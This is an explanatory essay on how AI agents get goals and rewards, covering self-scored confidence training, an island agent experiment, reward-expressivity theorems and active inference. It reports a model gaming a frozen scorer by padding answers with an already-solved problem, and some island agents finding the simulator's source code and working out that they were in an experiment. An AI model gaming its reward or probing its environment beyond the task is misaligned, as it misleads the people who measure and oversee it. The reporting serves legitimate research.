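A model can improve without finding out whether it was right, and results from a smaller model suggest why. Before confidence training, the smaller model responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, it solved 71.1%. It is unlikely to have learned so much mathematics from its own confidence. It probably already had much of the ability and learned to respond in a way that used it. Zhao, Kang and colleagues also take their results as evidence that such models have unrecognised abilities.

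This would limit what a model can learn from the method. If the model is confidently wrong about a fact, the reward reinforces the mistake. The method works only to the extent that confidence and correctness are correlated. They were in these tests, and the trained model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the confidence of the model trained with correct answers did.

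### How self-scored training collapses

During training, confidence can stop being a reliable sign of correctness. In one experiment, Zhao, Kang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score the solutions. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

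The trick works because the reward is an average. If a solution has 100 steps with an average certainty of 10, adding 100 easy steps with a certainty of 20 raises the average to 15 without improving the solution. The simulated agents that found a way to satisfy every inner need but failed their task had a similar problem.

The model did not learn this trick when the scorer was updated along with it. An updated scorer may stop rewarding a trick that a frozen one would keep rewarding. But the updates may not improve the scorer, since it gets no outside evidence about which answers are right.

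Other versions failed too. Training collapsed when the researchers measured certainty by entropy instead, gave rewards at random, or adjusted the model directly to increase its certainty rather than comparing several solutions to the same problem. The successful version also penalized moving too far from the original model, and a moderate penalty worked best. The original model therefore still constrained training, even though it did not score the answers.

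These experiments used fairly small models and small sets of problems. The successful version remained stable for a while, but the experiments don't show that it would stay stable over much longer training. The researchers expect that larger systems will need regular updates to the scorer, or a mixture of fixed and updated scores.

### Thirty hours on an island

In all these systems, a score defines what counts as progress for the model. Researchers at MIT left the score out in *Is this machine playing?*. They gave a coding assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a simulated body on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The assistant received a written description of its surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

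The first message was only "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the conversation, but the agent kept the text files where it had recorded events and useful techniques. Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours on the island. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, did not change.

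The agents built towers, climbed hills, bowled with the rock and spelled out words in cubes. One arranged eight cubes in a ring and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 sessions in a row, including a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor. A third set itself the goal of juggling and judged that it had succeeded after 50 cycles, then checked its record and found that it had been grabbing the cube back before it could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

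The agents also learned from their time on the island. The researchers gave them and 13 newcomers the same four tasks. One task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible in an hour. The original cubes were enough for two towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produced more cubes. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

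The researchers deleted parts of the agents' notes to check that the notes were responsible. When one agent lost its notes about the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks did not change. Six agents had discovered that an object thrown mid-jump flies much higher, which the researchers had not known was possible in their simulator. One agent took 60 seconds to throw a cube onto the highest point with its notes on this technique, and 19 minutes without them.

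Notes could also preserve mistakes, which nobody else on the island could correct. One agent recorded as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never climbed onto a raised platform in 30 hours. Another wrongly believed it had to build towers by throwing cubes, and it built taller ones after the researchers deleted that belief.

The new agents had no experience of the island, so the comparison shows that free activity taught the other agents something useful, but not that it taught them more than 30 hours of assigned practice would have.

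### Are the agents repeating human games?

The agents might have been repeating patterns from human writing. A language model trained on text about bowling, sandcastles and people stranded on islands can predict what a curious character would do next. The researchers argue that memorised examples cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because the environment was new to them and what they learned there later helped them.

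This reply is good about skills but weaker about goals. No text could have told the agents how throwing works on this particular island, but an agent can take the idea of bowling from human culture and still have to discover how the rock rolls. People also borrow when they invent goals. The adults who invented games in a simulated bedroom relied heavily on familiar parts such as throwing and stacking.

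The instructions, which described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, might also have produced the activity. When the researchers removed this description and shortened the other instructions, five new agents showed no clear difference in the range of things they did. These agents still had some guidance, because their memory files encouraged them to record techniques.

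The underlying model seems to matter more. Five agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full description but did a much narrower range of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 group spent more time resting or editing files. These agents also ran on different assistant software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. Still, it suggests that much of an agent's tendency to vary its activities comes from how its model was trained rather than from the island.

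Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. In early trials, some agents found the simulator's source code, and some worked out from nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began writing about what it was testing. The researchers then isolated each agent so it could not see those files.

Claude models also did much of the analysis. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities in the transcripts, and Claude Opus 5 rated how playful they were. This makes the ratings less independent than human ones would be, although the experiments with deleted notes do not depend on them. Researchers could test the sceptic's explanation by describing the island to the same model and asking for stories about an agent living there. If the stories contained the same activities in similar proportions, the explanation would look stronger.

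### How much of the standard comes from outside

| System | Who proposes the task | Who or what scores it | What stays fixed | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | A Gemini model, with guidance from people | Another Gemini model | The scoring instructions, which people adjusted to match human preferences | Yes |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python checks solutions, and the model's success rate determines the reward for writing problems | The rules of Python and both reward formulas | Yes |
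| Confidence training | People, who wrote the problems | The model's own confidence | The problems, the formula for confidence and the original model as an anchor | Yes |
| Island agents | The agent | The agent, if it chooses to | The weights, the island's rules and the message to continue | No, only the notes change |

Absolute Zero has the firmest outside standard for success because the model can't change what a given program returns, but every task has to be a program. SIMA 2 can attempt any task that someone can describe and film, but another model judges its attempts, and an agent might learn to exploit those judgments. Confidence training has no outside standard for a correct answer, although people still choose the questions.

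Although the island agents have no outside score, human influence on their goals may be the strongest of the four. That influence came before the experiment, through the text and training that shaped their weights.

An ordinary reward model describes the first three systems well because their designers specified in advance how to calculate each score. The island agents are harder to describe this way because a modeller would have to choose each reward after watching what the agent did, as with the children who followed the spiral.

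## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

Anyone who chooses a reward after watching an agent can usually find one that fits what it did. Some researchers make the bolder claim that a single simple reward, fixed beforehand, could explain why an agent develops many different goals and abilities. Others have worked out which goals a reward can express.

### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to minimise its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. Even an odd reward might require many abilities. An agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects may need to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually set up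 a pebble-collecting company.

"Reward is enough" makes a different claim from the reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can express every goal. Silver and colleagues argue that in a rich enough world, many different rewards would each lead to perception, language, social skill and other abilities, without anyone rewarding those abilities directly. This is much stronger than the claim, which they also accept, that a suitably chosen reward can in principle produce any behaviour.

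On this view, the goals of children and songbirds serve an overall reward. An animal needs many subgoals, such as foraging and fleeing, to maximise that reward, and a baby watches its mother because what it learns will bring reward later. Evolution supplies the newborn's brain, and the child acquires its later abilities by learning from an inborn reward. A child's game would then be a subgoal, or a side effect of a reward that usually helps children learn.

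A single fixed reward seems a poor fit for a machine that has to do whatever its user asks. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggest letting the reward change with the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, a neural network might calculate the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then correct the network. Silver and Sutton point out that the system still has a single overall reward, the user's feedback, and that the changing inner reward serves it. The worm-eating agents also had an overall reward and an inner reward that served it.

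The best evidence for the proposal comes from board games. AlphaZero received a reward of 1 for winning at Go and −1 for losing, and it discovered new openings without being directly rewarded for them. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee that an agent could learn fast enough in a more complex environment. A lecturer at McGill University describes their paper as a thought experiment.

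The proposal also does little to identify which reward a particular animal has. If rewards based on hunger, survival or pebbles would all produce the same abilities, those abilities are not evidence for one reward over another. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published reply, objects to representing reward as a single number and favours several separate rewards.

### Two buttons that no simple reward can handle

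Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards, the standard kind, cannot express some tasks. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every policy outside the set.

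Their simplest example has two states and two actions. Suppose an agent walks through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and presses one button in each. The task is to press each colour once, in either order. The rewards for red and blue are *a* and *b* in the first room and *c* and *d* in the second, and the discount is 0.9.

| Buttons pressed | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
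| Red, then blue | Yes | *a* + 0.9*d* |
| Blue, then red | Yes | *b* + 0.9*c* |
| Red, then red | No | *a* + 0.9*c* |
| Blue, then blue | No | *b* + 0.9*d* |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + 0.9(*c* + *d*), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable totals therefore cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are and whatever discount is used.

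If only red-then-blue were acceptable, a reward of 1 for red in the first room and 1 for blue in the second would express the task. The difficulty comes from accepting two solutions but not their mixtures. The task "always move in the same direction" has the same problem.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for a closely related case, where the acceptable policies must be exactly the optimal ones and may choose actions at random. A suitable Markov reward exists only if each state has its own list of allowed actions and the acceptable policies are exactly those that follow the lists. The reward is then 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. In the button task, both colours must be on the list in both rooms, so the lists also allow pressing red twice. For the same reason, no Markov reward has a single optimal policy that plays rock, paper and scissors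 equally often.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of policies in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets are not much like the goals people have, so these results do not show how often real goals cannot be written as rewards. The researchers also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

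The theorem shows that such tasks exist in some environments. Abel and Ho later say that it applies to every finite environment, which is too strong, because in a world with one state a reward can mark any set of actions as acceptable.

Either of two changes would let rewards express the button task. The agent can remember the first colour it pressed, which splits the second room into two states, and receive 1 for pressing the other colour there. Or it can have more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proved that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the button task, one reward could count red presses and another blue presses, and a policy would be acceptable if its undiscounted total for each was at least 1.

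### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) rather than from policies. Because the world is uncertain, an agent may also have to compare probability distributions over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

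To illustrate two of the conditions, suppose a firm wants to maximize its average profit while keeping its average emissions at or below 10.

| Option | Average profit | Average emissions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Plan B | 9 | 14 | No |
| Plan C | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 2.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 4.5 | 8 | Yes |

1. *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two options, even if it likes them equally. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare breaks this condition. That is different from not minding whether they get an apple or a banana.
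2. *Transitivity.* If the agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, it prefers coffee to juice. Someone who prefers juice to coffee goes round in a circle, and no set of numbers can do that.
3. *Independence.* Mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit, but it prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C.
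4. *Continuity.* If one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The firm ranks A above C and C above B. But any chance of B, however small, pushes a mixture of A and B over the limit and makes it worse than C, while A alone is better than C. There is no break-even point.
5. *Temporal indifference.* Adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends on that step, but cannot reverse it. The button task breaks this condition, because blue is better than red after a red press and worse after a blue one.

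Telic states can represent goals such as passing a café on 80% of walks, but preferring that mixture violates the independence axiom. If a walk past the café is worth *u* and any other walk is worth *v*, the mixture is worth 0.8*u* + 0.2*v* on average, which is never more than the larger of *u* and *v*. So no values for single walks can make the mixture better than both always passing the café and never passing it.

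A preference for avoiding risk can violate the fifth condition. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. If the agent scores each policy by its average total minus four times the variance, always choosing 1 scores 0.5 and choosing the opposite scores 1. The better policy's choice depends on the first result, so the agent has to remember that result.

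If preferences meet the first four conditions but not the fifth, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. Each history has a utility, which is a number for how good it is, and the reward for a step is the change in utility:

reward = utility of the history with this step − utility of the history without it

Bowling and colleagues warn that a bounded agent may be unable to compute this. With two possible observations and two actions, there are about 1.1 trillion histories of 20 steps. Sometimes a short summary of the history is enough, as in the button task, where the agent needs to remember only one colour. In general, though, a reward can exist in theory but be useless to the agent.

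People's choices often break the first four conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that people may have consistent goals but pursue them badly. That is reasonable, but it means a person's choices alone cannot show whether their goals meet the conditions.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics to explain what these theorems are about. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. For a goal, the form is whatever the agent stores, such as a reward function, a logical statement or a program. The meaning is the ranking of behaviours it implies. In the five-cell corridor, rewards of 1 and 7 for reaching the last cell have the same meaning because they rank all policies in the same order.

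The theorems are about which goals can be expressed in a given form. An agent with limited computation also needs that form to be easy to use. Eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, but Abel and Ho point out that the second is easier to plan for, because it is simpler to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

A small change to a reward can also change the goal it expresses. Suppose a runner training for a marathon gives herself 1 point for every minute she is faster than the day before. If her times alternate between 240 and 230 minutes, she earns 10 points every second day without getting any faster overall. If she also loses 1 point for every minute she is slower, her points over each two-day cycle add up to zero.

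Goals also combine differently from behaviours. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has a large cheese ahead of it, with a small blue cheese to the left of the path and a small pink one to the right. The rat curves left if it wants the large and blue cheeses, or right if it wants the large and pink ones. Averaging the two routes sends it straight ahead, past both small cheeses. If it combines the goals before planning a route, it can collect all three.

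Adding rewards before planning often works in the same way, but adding rewards is not quite the same as joining goals with "and". A rat that gets 1 point for each cheese might skip one that is too far away, whereas a rat whose goal is to collect all three would fail if it skipped any. A stored route cannot help with either version, because it does not record its purpose.

### Describing a reward and computing with one

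A reward can describe an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't compute with one. Such a description is very easy to write using the rule of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest. For example, the rule describes a thermostat perfectly if turning on the heating when the room is cold gets 0 and leaving it off gets −1, but the thermostat doesn't estimate values or learn from prediction errors.

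Three agents in the corridor could all walk from the first cell to the last, and the same reward would describe all three. Their behavior differs only when the goal moves.

| Agent | What it computes | What it does in cell 3 after learning that the goal is now cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule | "Step right" | Keeps going right |
| Stores values | Prediction errors from a reward | Goes right until experience changes the values |
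| Plans with a true-or-false test | Steps that make "the agent is in cell 1" true | Turns left at once |

A planner that adds up rewards would also pass this test, as it would the devaluation test. Telling the two kinds of planner apart requires other evidence, such as brain recordings. Researchers could not have discovered the finches' dopamine responses, for instance, from any description of the adult song.

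Conversely, an agent can use a reward in its computations without behaving as if it maximises that reward. The two-step planner's only reward is food, yet it starts by wandering at random in the corridor. Silver and colleagues say their main hypothesis is "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so it could be true of an animal whose brain contains no reward signal.

### Acting to make expectations come true

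Some proposals to move beyond external reward still use a reward. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, suggest that an agent should look after its own knowledge, such as a library of short programs for playing melodies. It should prefer a library that it can reliably change in many different ways. If four possible edits each lead to a different library, the agent has 2 bits of control, and if they all lead to the same one, it has none. The part of the agent that manages the library maximises this control as an intrinsic reward.

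Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, is the main attempt to do without reward. The agent has a model of the outcomes it expects to meet, and it acts to make them likely. For example, a person expects to be warm, and if they are cold, they can make the expectation true by putting on a coat. The agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(average of ln *p*) − (expected information gain)

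- *p* is the probability that the agent's preferences give to an outcome. A high value marks an outcome as one that ought to happen.
- The average is over the outcomes that the action might have.
- The expected information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about hidden facts.

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.9 to getting a snack and 0.1 to getting nothing. The agent knows that Machine A works at random 80% of the time. Machine B either always works or never works, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely.

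| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| −(average of ln *p*) | 0.545 | 1.204 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.693 |
| Expected free energy | 0.545 | 0.511 |

The agent tries machine B to find out whether it works, even though machine A is more likely to give it a snack. If the agent wants the snack more, with preferred probabilities of 0.99 for a snack and 0.01 for no snack, the expected free energy is lower for A (0.929) than for B (1.614), so it chooses A.

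By the same arithmetic, active inference becomes reward maximisation when reward has enough weight. For any reward, *p* can be set proportional to *e* raised to the power of *b* × reward. Then ln *p* is *b* × reward minus a constant, so a larger *b* gives reward more weight without changing the information gain. Once *b* is large enough, the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected reward and uses information gain only to break ties. In the example, where a snack has a reward of 1, *b* rises from about 2.2 to 4.6.

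This argument covers a single step. In *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (2023), Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues proved that the standard method can find the best actions for one step ahead but not beyond. It compares fixed sequences of actions, so it cannot plan to read a sign and then go whichever way the sign points. A later version, which considers how the agent's beliefs will change, can find the best actions over any finite number of steps.

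Silver and colleagues object that minimising surprise does not produce an intelligence that people can direct towards many different goals. Changing the preferences in the formula changes the goal, which partly answers this objection. But the preferences then serve largely the same purpose as a reward, and something still has to set them. A modeller could also treat ln *p* as the reward and the information gain as a bonus, provided the state included the agent's beliefs. Active inference is therefore better understood as a different account of what the agent computes than as a way to have goals that rewards cannot describe.

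### Neurons that were said to learn Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues tested a prediction of this theory in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022). They grew human or mouse neurons on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the neurons, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle.

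When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to make their inputs predictable, they should learn to hit the ball. Cultures given this feedback had longer rallies later in a 20-minute session than in its first five minutes, and did better than cultures without it. The improvement was modest, and none played well.

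Much of the criticism concerned the word "sentience". Balci and colleagues replied in 2023 that the results did not justify claims of sentience or intelligence. Kagan and colleagues had used "sentience" narrowly, to mean responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, but most readers take it to imply feeling.

The experiment also does not show that the neurons were minimising surprise. A reward model with −1 for each miss makes the same prediction if the random stimulation works as a punishment. An even simpler explanation is that the stimulation disrupts whatever activity came before a miss, while the patterns that lead to hits stay intact. The network could then improve without representing a goal, a reward or an expectation.

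In a 2024 preprint, researchers from the same company, Cortical Labs, reported that such cultures improved faster than standard reinforcement learning programs given the same small amount of play. This is useful further evidence, but it is not an independent replication and does not separate the explanations. A better test would match the two kinds of feedback for length and strength, leaving predictability as the only difference, and then swap them. The neurons should then learn to miss if predictability is what matters.
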